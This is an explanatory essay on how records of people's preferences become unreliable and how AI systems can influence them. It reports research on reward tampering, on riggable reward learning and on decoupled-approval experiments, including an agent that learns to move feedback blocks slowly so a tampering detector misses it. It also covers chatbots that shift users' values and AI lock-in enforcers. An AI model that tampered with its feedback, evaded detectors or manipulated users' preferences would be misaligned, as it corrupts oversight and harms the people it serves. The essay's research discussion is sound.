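If the record of people's preferences is updated while a system is working, the system can influence what goes into it. It could then get a higher score by interfering with the feedback instead of doing what people want, which is called reward tampering. For example, a personal assistant trained on its user's satisfaction might gradually turn the user into someone who gives high ratings to everything.

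*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) shows that a system can do something similar by choosing whom to ask. In its example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and accepts the answer. The mother would say "banker", which can earn the child a reward of 10, and the father would say "doctor", which can earn only 1. A child who maximizes the eventual reward therefore asks the mother. If asking her costs 1 point whichever career the child then pursues, the child still asks her, because 9 is more than 1, even though asking the father and then pursuing the same career would score 1 point more by either parent's standard.

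A learning process is called riggable if the learner's actions can change, on average, which reward function it ends up with. It is uninfluenceable if the right reward function depends only on facts outside the learner's control. For example, if two parents always agree, asking either one reveals what both think. An assistance game is uninfluenceable in theory, because the person's wishes are settled before the game begins.

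A learner can also gain by not asking. In one of their simulations, both parents would have said "doctor", but the learner weighted doctor and banker equally until it asked. It went for the banker's money without asking, a choice worth 4.9 by its own calculation and −0.1 by the correct reward function. A program that both surveyed residents and chose what to build could do the same by surveying only the neighbourhood that wanted the easiest project, or by cancelling the survey.

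A program can still have a reason to manipulate a process that it cannot rig. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays white or black, and the program is rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can reverse the rule so that it is rewarded if its side loses. The chance that it will be rewarded for a white win is 50% either way, so the process is unriggable by the formal definition. The program still reverses the rule, because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

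Armstrong and his co-authors propose basing the reward on what people would have said if the system had followed some fixed policy, such as never being switched on. The system then gains nothing by influencing people, as with the counterfactual oracle. But the designers must define in advance exactly what counts as asking a resident. They also warn that a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Letting people correct the record therefore also gives an optimizing system a reason to influence their corrections.

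This is a strong argument for separating learning what people prefer from choosing what to do. A program that only surveys residents, and has no stake in what anyone builds, gains nothing by asking one neighbourhood instead of another.

### Asking about an action the system did not take

Decoupled approval tries to remove the incentive to tamper without separating learning from choosing. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system takes an action and receives feedback on it. If the action interferes with the feedback and produces a high score, training makes the system more likely to take it again. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) proposes that the system instead draw two actions independently from its current policy. The system carries out one, asks a person for feedback on the other, and is trained only on that feedback.

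Suppose a system can either work, which a person would score 1, or tamper, which she would score 0. Tampering adds 10 to the next score the system receives. With ordinary feedback, working scores 1 and tampering scores 10, so the system learns to tamper. With decoupled approval, the system asks about an action chosen independently of the one it takes. If it currently tampers 20% of the time, tampering adds an average of 2 points to the score for whichever action it asks about. The average score is therefore 3 for working and 2 for tampering. Working is still 1 point ahead, so the system learns to work.

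The experiment tested this in a simulated 3D world where an agent had to collect apples. The feedback was stored as the distance between two blocks, which the agent could push. The experiment applied decoupling to two common learning methods, policy gradients and Q-learning.

| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average reward from the task |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rewards | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary rewards with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
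| Approval, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Rewards the agent could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Much of the reduction in tampering came before decoupling, because the approval agents considered only the score for their next action. They tampered when a block was in their way but did not seek blocks out. Decoupling then cut the remaining tampering by half or more. With policy gradients, tampering fell to 6%, the same rate as for an agent that could gain nothing by moving the blocks. The detector did worse than expected because it missed small movements, and the agent learned to move the blocks a little at a time.

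The guarantee assumes that tampering changes the score by the same amount whichever action the question is about. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that this is often unrealistic, because some actions specifically raise approval of themselves. For example, an advertising campaign might persuade residents that advertising campaigns are a good use of money. In the example above, suppose tampering adds 10 only when the question is about tampering. If the system tampers 20% of the time, questions about tampering return an average of 2 and questions about working return 1, so it learns to tamper more. If it tampers less than 10% of the time, working still scores higher. Decoupling may therefore keep tampering rare if it starts out rare, but fail to reduce it once it is common.

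It also needs someone who can judge an action's long-term effects without seeing it carried out. In the experiment, a network trained on the true rewards did this. A resident would find it harder to judge the long-term effects of a concert stage that nobody has built.

### Choosing the best of many suggestions

Querying a record once puts little pressure on it. If a planner checks whether residents would rather have shade or open lawn, the answer may be wrong, but no search has selected it because of an error. If she requests 1,000 designs and builds the one with the highest score, she is doing best-of-1,000 selection, and the divergence is 5.9 whether a person or a program makes the final choice. Leaving construction to people therefore does not prevent overoptimization, but it gives them a chance to reject the result.

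She can make better use of that chance if the program shows her several different designs with high scores. In Gans's example, the highest-scoring design out of 100 is probably a sculpture garden, but a shaded park is almost certain to come next, and she may see that it is better. This works only if the person judging can see the fault. A reader without legal training might well have preferred the legal model's later answers, with their extra citations.

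The number of designs she reads can also be misleading. If forty firms each test 1,000 designs against the county's published preferences and submit only their top scorer, she will read forty proposals, but the highest-scoring one will have been selected from 40,000 designs.

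## How a record goes out of date

Even a planner who reads a record without searching it for the highest score has to consider how old it is. Bowling Green's consultation lasted 33 days, and the county wants to use the results to plan for 2050.

Suppose a resident votes for a riverfront park, then votes for a concert stage when asked again ten years later. How the planner should respond depends on why her answer changed. If she was nearly indifferent both times, each answer was partly luck, and the planner should average them. If she changed her mind after her children grew up, the old answer no longer describes her. If an assistant she talks to every day nudged her towards the stage, the new answer may be the less trustworthy one. If the word "park" has changed its meaning, because the parks that cities now build are mostly paved and full of cafés, somebody has to translate the old answer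 before using it.

### Noise in the answers

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two imaginary patients should receive the only available kidney. Eight features described each patient, including the number of dependent children, the years of life a transplant would add, and past violent crimes. Participants judged 60 pairs in each of up to five sessions over as much as two weeks. The analysis covers the 404 of 1,410 participants who gave valid answers in at least three sessions.

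Six of the pairs came up twice in every session. The researchers shuffled the order of the features and swapped the patients' positions so that people would not recognise the repeated pairs. They then calculated each person's response stability, the share of times they gave their more common answer to a repeated pair. Someone who saw a pair ten times and chose patient A eight times has a response stability of 0.8. On average, people departed from their usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair. They were most consistent when seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other, and less consistent when the features were evenly divided.

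Model stability measures whether a person's way of deciding has changed, even if her answers to the six repeated pairs have not. The researchers fitted a simple statistical model to each person's answers from each session, which estimated how much weight she gave to each feature. They had the models from two sessions predict her choices on the same 10,000 random pairs, and compared the predictions by the formula

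(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two models agree on 85% of the pairs and chance alone would produce 50% agreement, model stability is 0.7. Stability tended to be lower for sessions that were further apart, but the correlation was only −0.12.

Keswani and colleagues divided people at the median of each measure. Of these people, 147 were stable on both measures and 153 were unstable on both. Another 49 gave steady answers while their models shifted, and 55 gave unsteady answers while their models stayed much the same. People with steady answers tended to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on. Those who were unstable on both measures changed the weights most.

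This instability makes people harder to predict. When the researchers trained a separate model on each person's choices, the error rate was up to 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both. The gap was 5 points with a single language model trained on everyone's answers, though that model did worse for all four groups. For the least stable people, models trained on one session also made more errors on later questions, and the increase was clear in three of four tests.

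Much of this could still be noise. If a resident has a 90% chance of choosing the park on any given day, two of her answers will disagree 18% of the time even though her preferences never change. Keswani and colleagues argue that the instability isn't merely random, because people changed their answers more often on pairs they found difficult. That is weak evidence, since the Bradley–Terry model also predicts more reversals when two options have similar scores. The growing prediction errors are better evidence of real change, but they appear mainly among the least stable people.

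Choices alone also cannot explain why someone changed. A participant who began to consider only two features may have been tired, in which case a developer should prefer her earlier answers. Or she may have worked out what mattered to her, which would be a reason to prefer the later ones. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers need to collect people's reasons as well as their choices.

### Changes over months and years

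Judgments about imaginary kidney patients, collected over two weeks, are weak evidence of what a town will want in 2050. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) followed 160 people for 13 weeks. Participants described something new they planned to do in the next two weeks, listed six preferences it might affect, and rated those preferences on a seven-point scale before and after. After 17.5% of the 470 events with complete ratings, two to five of the six preferences had shifted by at least three points. That figure includes shifts that would have happened anyway, so the events probably caused fewer.

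Broad values, such as security or achievement, change more slowly. *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* (Leijen, van Herk and Bardi, 2022) followed 1,599 Dutch people for 12 years. It ranked them on each value and calculated the correlation between the rankings from different years, where 1 means that everyone kept the same place. The average correlation was 0.53 between 2008 and 2009, and 0.44 between 2008 and 2020, so most of the mismatch was already there after one year. If people's values barely changed in that year, the gap between 0.53 and 1 is mainly noise in the questionnaire, and dividing 0.44 by 0.53 to correct for it gives a rough estimate of 0.83 for the stability of the values themselves over 12 years.

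Young adults changed the most. The 12-year correlation was 0.34 for millennials and 0.47 for baby boomers, and millennials came to care less about stimulation and more about security. How stability changes with age depends on the value. In the German panel study *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, openness to change became more stable between participants' late twenties and their forties, while conservation, which covers values such as tradition and security, became less stable.

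Lake, Bardi and colleagues (2024), in *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits*, add that values tend to be more stable when people consider them important. Their data come from 2,875 Australians questioned two years apart. A planner could therefore rely for longer on a record of what residents care about most than on their votes about particular layouts. But a planner who knows that residents value security still doesn't know whether they would prefer a park or a concert stage.

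A town's record can also go out of date without anyone changing their mind. Leijen and colleagues found that millennials value pleasure more than any older generation does. As older residents die and newcomers arrive, the average answer changes even if each person's stays the same. Asking the original participants again would not reveal this, because they will not include many of the people using the riverfront in 2050.

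Some of the best evidence concerns records that people make specifically for later use, such as advance directives, which state the medical treatments someone would want or refuse if she could no longer decide. *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025) reviewed 25 studies covering 5,711 patients. In ten of the studies, at least half of the patients changed their goals or preferences. Changes often went with a change in health or mood, or with a poor understanding of the illness. The review recommends preparing patients and families to decide when the time comes, instead of relying on wishes written in advance.

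The review counts a patient as unstable if she changed her answer even once, and instability was more common in studies where patients were asked more often. Random variation in answers would produce the same pattern. A patient who gives her usual answer 90% of the time has an 18% chance of appearing unstable if she is asked twice, but a 52% chance if she is asked seven times. The share of patients who really changed their minds may therefore be well below half.

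van Wijmen, Pasman and colleagues (2018), in *Stability of end-of-life preferences in relation to health status and life-events*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They followed more than 5,000 Dutch holders of advance directives for six years. Among those who had recently experienced an illness, a death in the family or another major event, 97% to 98% said that their wishes had stayed the same or become stronger. But the researchers asked people whether they had changed instead of comparing their answers over time, and someone can change her mind without noticing. These people had also joined associations that campaign on end-of-life questions, so they probably had firmer views than most patients. The two findings are compatible if strong, considered wishes last and hesitant ones do not. A record would then be more useful if it included how sure people were.

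An assistant that talks to someone every day might notice a change sooner than a questionnaire would. Li and colleagues tested this with six months of simulated conversations per user. For example, a user who prefers open-ended philosophical discussion might mention becoming a chief executive, and from then on want direct answers without saying so. The best of 25 models picked the right reply from five options 52.8% of the time. When models were wrong about a changed preference, they chose the outdated reply 29% of the time on average, compared with 25% if their errors had been spread evenly across the four wrong replies.

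That is only a slight bias towards the past, and the researchers had deliberately kept the hardest questions. In a more informative test, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon read only the relevant conversations and scored 27% and 58%. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised their scores by 22 and 11 points. The conversations included both the old preference and the news of the promotion, but the models often failed to infer that the promotion had made the preference out of date. Better storage helps when the user has stated the change. In an example from *VitaBench 2.0* (2026), a memory that crossed out a user's old liking for spicy food and pork served her better than one that searched her past records. When a user has not stated the change, the simplest remedy is to ask her.

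### When asking or advising changes the answer

Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue in *Constructive Alignment* that people often form a preference while answering a question about it. They cite a classic experiment in which people liked a medical treatment more when told how many patients survived than when told how many died, although the numbers were equivalent. A county that asks residents whether they would "protect" the riverfront from flats may be creating some of the opposition it records.

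The problem is worse when a system gains by changing people. Most formal models of AI leave this out, because they give a person one fixed reward function. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, replace it with a family of functions, R_θ, where θ stands for the person's current state of mind, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. At each step, the system's action affects both the world and θ:

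T(next state, next θ | state, θ, action)

The same action can then have several values, depending on which version of the person judges it.

In the paper's main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob currently rates seeing the theories at −100, but seeing them makes him a believer who rates each further one at 100. Suppose the system maximizes the sum of the ratings Bob gives at each step. Over three steps, showing him the theories yields −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, while doing nothing yields 0, so the system converts him. His later ratings are sincere, and the system has not tampered with the feedback or misread what he wants.

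Shortening the system's planning horizon would prevent this, since one step of influence loses 100 and gains nothing. But a short horizon can create other incentives to influence people. Clickbait raises a user's interest immediately and damages her trust later, so only a system with a longer horizon has an incentive to avoid it. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no choice of horizon reliably removes the incentive to influence people.

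A program that only surveys residents lacks this incentive, but a system can influence people even if it gains nothing from doing so. A published forecast can influence them, as in the example of the town that follows the crowd, and recent experiments suggest that an ordinary conversation can too.

In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026), 200 Americans advised people facing real dilemmas. Some first talked the dilemma over with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had instructions to help them think without recommending anything or promoting any values. The others read a fixed, AI-written list of considerations. Right afterwards, the people who had talked to a chatbot gave more weight to personal interests, such as achievement, than the readers did, by 0.31 to 0.43 points on the questionnaire's scale (about 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations). The effect was in a similar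 direction for all three chatbots. By the next dilemma, which everyone handled without AI, the difference had almost disappeared. The conversations took about four minutes longer than the reading, which may explain part of the effect.

A shift in preferences that fades within minutes would hardly matter to someone choosing where to live, but it could matter a great deal in a consultation where a chatbot helps residents think and then immediately asks them to vote, because the record would keep the temporary answer. A planner could reduce the risk by asking residents again a week later.

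The effects of deliberate persuasion seem to last longer. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 53 people rated how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale, then discussed some of them with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their ratings. When the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and was 6.8 two weeks later. When it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and was 4.7 two weeks later. Ratings did not change after discussions with a neutral chatbot, which people found as likable and convincing as the persuasive one. The persuasive chatbot always argued towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway. Teng and colleagues report that further checks ruled out this drift as the explanation, but the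 experiment needs repeating with more people.

In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), 336 people discussed American defence spending with a chatbot that presented the same facts in either pacifist or fiscally conservative terms. One conversation shifted people's views, but sometimes away from the chatbot's position when its values clashed with theirs.

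Using AI over time can change what people want from it. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports that after 28 days of conversations with AI, the share of about 980 participants who named AI as a preferred partner for discussing personal matters rose from 25.4% to 31.9%. The increase was larger among people the researchers assigned to personal or open-ended conversations than among those assigned to impersonal ones, which suggests that the conversations caused part of it. A company that then trained its assistant on users' current preferences would find more support for its product, partly because people had been using it.

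An out-of-date record can also hold people back. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model a user whose assistant acts on a stored picture of her values. Leaving out random variation and the influence of friends, each step works like this:

new V = V + α(M − V) + w(E − V)

new M = M + λ(V − M)

V is her values, M is the assistant's record of them, and E is the values that would suit her present circumstances. The assistant pulls V towards M with strength α, experience pulls V towards E with strength w, and the assistant updates M at rate λ.

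Suppose all three start at 0, and then her circumstances change so that E becomes 1. If w is 0.1 and the assistant has no influence, her values reach 0.65 after ten steps. If α is 0.4 and λ is 0.05, they reach only 0.24, because the assistant keeps treating her as the person she used to be. Faster updating, with λ at 0.5, brings them to 0.45, but she still adapts more slowly than she would have alone. In this example she would catch up eventually, but if circumstances keep changing, she can stay behind indefinitely.

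Tomašev and colleagues regard this as a route to lock-in. Their model assumes that some values suit the circumstances best and that people gradually learn them, which is easier to accept for work habits than for moral convictions. Nobody has measured α over years. But the model shows that an old record is harmful because the person keeps encountering it. A file of old votes in the planning office has an α of zero for a resident who never sees it.

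### When the words stop fitting the world

A record of people's wishes can go out of date even if the wishes don't change, because it describes them in terms of a particular model of the world. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) considers an agent that learned classical physics and has the goal of keeping a room at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects. Its utility function refers to things that the new model may not contain, so the agent cannot score any outcome until the function is translated into the new model's terms.

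In his worked example, an agent believes that it is in a corridor with four positions. Its goal is to stand at the right-hand end, which is worth 1, while everywhere else is worth 0. It can move left or right and see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it discovers that there are five positions. It needs a rule that matches each new position to an old one, so that it can look up the old value.

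de Blanc chooses the rule that makes the two models predict each other as well as possible. The program takes a position in the new model, translates it into the old one, predicts the result of a step to the right, and translates that back. It compares the answer with the new model's own prediction, does the same in the other direction and for steps to the left, and also checks that matching positions look alike to the agent. It then adjusts the translation to reduce the total mismatch. The last column of the table applies his translation to a richer goal, in which the four old positions were worth 0, 2, 4 and 10.

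| New position | Matching old position | Value under the original goal | Value under the richer goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 10 |

The agent still goes to the right-hand end, as most people would expect. De Blanc called the method ad hoc and said it would take too much computing for large models. Even in the corridor, the search settled on different translations from different starting points, and he kept the best of ten runs. He also considered a goal that refers only to the agent's own inputs, such as a reward signal. Such a goal would never need translating, but he rejected it because the signal only stands in for the changes people care about, and the agent might manipulate it.

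A more basic limitation is that the method matches things by how they behave and ignores why people wanted them. Suppose Bowling Green's record gives a riverfront layout a point for every parking space, because residents wanted to reach the river easily. By 2050, self-driving cars may drop people off and wait at a depot outside town. The depot behaves most like the old car park, so the method might award points for a bigger depot. If the record had included the residents' reason, a planner could see that she should count places to drop people off instead.

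Tzeng and Dignum (2025) note in *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* that a concrete reading of a value that works today can become outdated. More abstract wording lasts longer but settles fewer disagreements. In their example, one person defends a polluting factory as good for the community because it brings jobs, and another opposes it as bad for the community because it pollutes. A record that kept both the abstract value, "easy to reach", and its concrete reading, "parking spaces", would give a later reader something specific to use and a way to tell when it no longer applied.

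People who read old documents routinely adapt them to the present, often without noticing. A planner who finds a request for telephone boxes in a plan from 1985 will probably not build any. A program that maximizes a stored function needs an explicit rule to make the same adjustment. This is an argument for leaving the choice to a reader, although she may interpret the request in favour of what she already wanted to build.

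### Which preferences count

A planner who knew exactly how and why every resident's wishes had changed would still have to decide which wishes to follow. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways for a system that acts on people's preferences to make this choice. They found that each either rewards influence that people might object to or makes the system so cautious that it often does nothing.

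One answer is to follow the preferences people had when they made the record. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she asks it for a burger. The assistant can protect her from temptation only by holding her to the earlier instruction. Advance directives also rely on following a person's earlier instructions.

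But the record may have been made at a bad time. If it dates from after Bob became a conspiracy theorist, a system that optimizes for it will keep him that way, and will convert him again if he recovers. Asking him for a new record might not help, since the converted Bob would state the same preferences. An early record can also lead to a life that the person comes to hate. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek longs to be a poet but would be miserable as one. A system that followed his original ambition would encourage him to become a poet and keep him writing after he wanted to stop.

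Following current preferences avoids both outcomes, and it suits a planner, because the people who use the riverfront are the ones who have to live with it. But it gives a system that can influence people the incentive to convert Bob. It also means ignoring Alice's instruction once she wants the burger.

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes a compromise. As Tomašev and colleagues summarize his view, a rational choice should be guided by a weighted combination of the values of a person's past, present and expected future selves. Suppose a resident's three selves value a park at 2, 6 and 9, and a concert stage at 9, 7 and 2. With weights of 0.2 for the past, 0.5 for the present and 0.3 for the future, the park scores

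0.2 × 2 + 0.5 × 6 + 0.3 × 9 = 6.1

and the stage scores 5.9. If the weights for the past and the future change places, the stage wins by 6.6 to 5.4.

This method counts all three selves, but somebody has to set the weights, and here the weights decide the result. The scores also have to be on a common scale, so that a 9 from her younger self means as much as a 9 from her older self. The hardest part is that her future self may depend on the choice. If the county builds the stage, she may come to love concerts and score it 8 instead of 2. Counting the 8 would give the project credit for changing her, but using the 2 would mean consulting a future self who won't exist if the stage changes her.

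Carroll and colleagues suggest a stricter rule, under which a system may influence someone only if every version of her that could result would consider the system's behaviour at least as good as doing nothing. This permits a language course that every version of her would be glad of. It rules out converting Bob, but it also rules out helping him recover once he has been converted, because he would then object.

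Another approach is to ask what people would want after reflection. In 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition, in which an AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be, and act where those wishes agreed. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, later described a more formal version of indirect normativity, which means specifying a way to find the right goal instead of the goal itself. He imagined a person who has as much time and computing power as she needs to think, and then writes down a utility function. The AI's goal would be the function she would write in that hypothetical situation.

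These proposals record a procedure instead of an answer. A procedure can take account of new facts, new concepts and changes of mind, so it avoids much of what makes a vote go out of date. Carroll and colleagues classify extrapolated volition as a choice of one privileged reward function, and point out that this choice already requires a moral judgment. They also note that people may never be able to become the wiser self they aspire to be. Even a system that optimized for the right function might change people so that they no longer agreed with it, as happened to Derek.

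A procedure also produces nothing until someone runs it or estimates its result. Suppose Warren County recorded only an instruction to build whatever residents would choose after a year of informed discussion. Someone would have to decide which residents to include, what information to show them, who should lead the discussion, and what to do if the residents still disagreed at the end. Yudkowsky and Christiano left the equivalent work to a very capable AI that would also act on the result, so their proposals do not separate learning what people want, choosing what to do, and doing it.

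The county could keep the recording of preferences separate from the power to act on them by holding the discussion, although a year of meetings would give organisers many chances to influence the residents, and the result would start to go out of date as soon as the meetings ended. Or it could ask a predictor like the one LawZero is designing to estimate what the residents would conclude, and leave the decision to officials. But a scoring rule compares predictions with what happened, and a discussion that never takes place has no result to compare them with. An official could check an ordinary record against the votes and find a mistake in the count. With an estimate, she could check only the reasoning, and a resident who disagreed with it would have no vote of her own to point to.

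## What a stored record achieves when nothing enforces it

An official can check a record against the original votes only if somebody has kept them. Keeping Bowling Green's votes until 2050 should be easy, and in principle people could keep them far longer. In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that future technology could preserve detailed values for millions of years without losing any information. They also argue that people could build institutions that pursue those values for just as long. Both arguments assume artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person, and both concern what is possible, not what is likely. The writers are more confident about preserving the information than about keeping an institution faithful to it.

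A record without an enforcing agent relies only on the argument about preservation.

### Keeping the copies correct

Suppose a computer stores one bit of the record, a 0 or a 1, and each copy of the bit has a 0.001 chance of going wrong in any period. With three copies, a maintenance program can compare them at the end of each period and overwrite any copy that disagrees with the other two. It gets the bit wrong only if at least two copies fail in the same period, which has a probability of

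3 × 0.001² × 0.999 + 0.001³ ≈ 0.000003

With five copies, the probability of losing a given bit in one period is about 0.00000001. Long records need this extra protection because a record of a million bits would lose about three bits per period with three copies, but only about one every 100 periods with five. More efficient codes can protect a long message using a small, fixed multiple of its original storage.

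Most of the benefit comes from the repairs. Over 1,000 periods, a single copy has a 63% chance of going wrong, while three copies with regular repairs have a 0.3% chance of losing the bit. Without repairs, the chance that at least two of the three copies have gone wrong is 69%, which is worse than the risk with a single copy.

Even a record that nobody enforces needs a maintainer, a person or machine that compares the copies, replaces worn-out disks and keeps the power on. The maintainer doesn't need to know what the residents wanted or have the power to build anything, but it does need permission to overwrite every copy. The calculation assumes that copies fail independently, and Finnveden and his co-authors point out that no error-correcting code can save data inside a computer that a meteor hits. They recommend keeping copies in many places, so that only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate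 act could destroy them all. A dishonest maintainer could destroy them deliberately. Publishing the record would help, because other people could then keep copies that the maintainer cannot change.

### Why the reader drifts

Error correction ensures that a computer stores data and runs programs correctly, but it doesn't stop a correctly running program from learning something that changes how it behaves. Any system that pursues recorded values has to learn about the world and adjust its methods. People seem to hold their values as a mixture of intuitions, rules of thumb and habits of thought. If AI systems do the same, new experience could occasionally shift their values.

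For example, a county might store the instruction "keep the riverfront open to everyone" and give it to a program that manages the site. At first, the program interprets this as a ban on fences and entry fees. After handling complaints for twenty years, it treats people as excluded if noise keeps them away, so it bans concerts. The program now acts on a different value, although the stored instruction hasn't changed.

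A cleaner design would keep an AI system's goals separate from the rest of its thinking, perhaps as an explicit utility function. New facts would then change its beliefs and methods but not its goals. If the goals were stored in a file, keeping enough copies would preserve them, and most other precautions against drift would be unnecessary.

The values file is also the easiest kind of record to separate from the power to act, because a developer could take it out, read it and store it unused. But the same design would make enforcement unusually durable. Once a powerful agent was working from the file, nothing it learned would change its goals, and it would accept correction only if the file gave it a reason to. Anyone who could edit the file would control the agent. The file's meaning could also change, because the file describes goals using concepts that the agent may later revise, as de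 Blanc's agent did when it learned new physics.

### Keeping the reader unchanged

If values are not stored in a separate file, an institution could keep an untouched copy of the whole reader. When a difficult case came up, the institution would start the copy, give it only the information it needed to judge the case, and shut it down afterward. Because the copy would have done no previous work, it could not have drifted over the years.

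Someone would still have to explain the riverfront of 2050 to a copy of a reader stored in 2026, and the choice of explanation might determine the copy's answer. Finnveden and his co-authors suggest starting several copies, giving each a different summary with the arguments in a different order, and letting some of them advise on how to brief the others. They expect this to remove much of the arbitrariness, though not all of it.

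Majority votes help when drift is random. If each of five readers has an independent 10% chance of having drifted, the chance that most of them have is about 0.9%. But one persuasive argument might change all five and make the vote unanimous. To catch this, an untouched, less-informed copy could read an accurate summary of a better-informed copy's reasoning and object if that reasoning broke a rule the untouched copy never wanted broken. This check can also reject a real improvement, because someone who has just heard a good argument may look corrupted to a person who has not heard it.

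An institution that feared drift enough could limit what its readers encounter. It might use simple AI systems to screen out troublesome arguments, or pick a safe but second-best option whenever a dilemma seemed likely to change the readers' values. At the extreme, it could halt philosophy and new technology. Forethought's paper notes that even an incoherent set of values could last this way, because nobody would make the philosophical progress needed to expose the incoherence. This approach would keep the readers faithful to the record by preventing both from improving, and the three writers hope that few institutions would choose it.

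Formation Research, a group that studies lock-in, accepts the argument about storage but wants to make lock-in less stable. One of its proposals is to restart a controlling AI system regularly to weaken its control. Finnveden and his co-authors use resets for the opposite purpose, to restore the system's original values. A reset restores those values in either case. It weakens the system's control only if other people can act during the restart, or if the system can no longer manage a world that has changed since its values were stored.

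### Records that have to run

Written records cannot answer many new questions. The Bible's writers, for example, did not record enough of their views for anyone to work out what they would have thought about dilemmas that new technology has created. A stored mind could answer such questions better. It might be a whole-brain emulation (a detailed computer copy of a human brain) or an AI system that had discussed many borderline cases with the people whose values it was meant to keep. A planner in 2050 could ask it whether a depot for self-driving cars counts as access to the river.

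But someone would have to run a mind before she could learn anything from it, whereas she could just read a list of votes. Once running, the mind would be an oracle, a system that thinks about the question and chooses what to tell her, and its answers could influence her in the ways that make oracles hard to control. Storage is therefore separate from action only while the mind is switched off, and she can't use it then.

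Two copies of the same person might also come into conflict, because each cares about its own happiness. Finnveden and his co-authors warn that repeatedly resetting or testing human minds would raise severe ethical problems, and that the same might be true of AI systems whose interests matter morally. A list of votes avoids these problems because it has no interests, but the planner cannot learn from it what the people who made it would have thought about the depot.

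### The case for leaving a record unenforced

Enforcing recorded preferences can also preserve the mistakes in them. In 1950, many American towns segregated their parks by race. Suppose one of them had recorded its majority's wishes and built an institution that could enforce them forever. Later residents could not have changed the rule, however many came to reject it. If the town had only recorded those wishes, later residents could have opened the parks to everyone and still read what an earlier generation had wanted.

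Lock-in requires an institution with the power and the motive to keep things as they are, and even a perfect record of values supplies neither. Enforcement over very long periods could require extensive control over people. Finnveden and his co-authors describe the extreme option of assigning a loyal AI system to watch every person, though they think much less would probably be enough.

The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill have both discussed a "long reflection", in which humanity would first make itself safe from catastrophe, then spend a long time working out what to do with its future before taking irreversible steps. Unenforced records would suit this well, because people could keep votes, reasons and minority objections as material for the discussion without letting any of them decide the outcome.

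But the long reflection needs someone who can stop any group from seizing permanent control. If the chance of a seizure is 0.1% each year, the chance over 1,000 years is 63%. One possibility is an institution that resists every source of change except a few that people have approved, such as voting or moral reflection. It would enforce the rules for how society changes without deciding the outcome. The long reflection is a good reason not to enforce today's preferences, but it still needs an agent to enforce its own rules.

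### The case that such a record will fail

Without an enforcing agent, what happens to a record depends on whoever already has power. Their easiest option is to ignore it. A council that wants to sell the riverfront can leave the consultation results in a filing cabinet and face no consequences unless residents complain.

Officials can also follow a record in name while changing what it means. Suppose a county has stored the instruction to "preserve democracy" and uses an AI system to interpret it. Whoever chooses the system, decides which disputes to send it and writes the briefing can influence its answers without changing the text of the instruction. If the same people control the archive, they can restrict access to it, or repeat the consultation until they like the result and store only that one. The long reflection could go wrong in the same way. Finnveden and his co-authors note that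 a small group in power could spend centuries reflecting and gradually settle its values, and the outcome would be that group's considered opinion.

Enforcement also makes bargains possible. Suppose a neighbourhood agrees to accept flats now in return for a park in ten years. If nothing enforces the promise of a park, a later council may sell the land once the flats are finished. Residents who expect this may refuse the flats, even though both sides would have gained from the deal. Finnveden and his co-authors suggest that nations with different values could jointly design AI systems that embody a compromise and give those systems the power to uphold it. An unenforced record of the same compromise would be useful only while every side wanted to keep it.

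The danger of lock-in depends on how powerful and permanent the enforcer is, and so far the evidence about permanent enforcers is theoretical. Researchers can measure whether people follow the records they have.

### How often people follow advance directives

Advance directives are the best-studied records that people make for others to follow. Some list treatments, and others name someone to decide for the patient. The law gives directives some force, but often nobody is assigned to find the document and make sure it takes effect.

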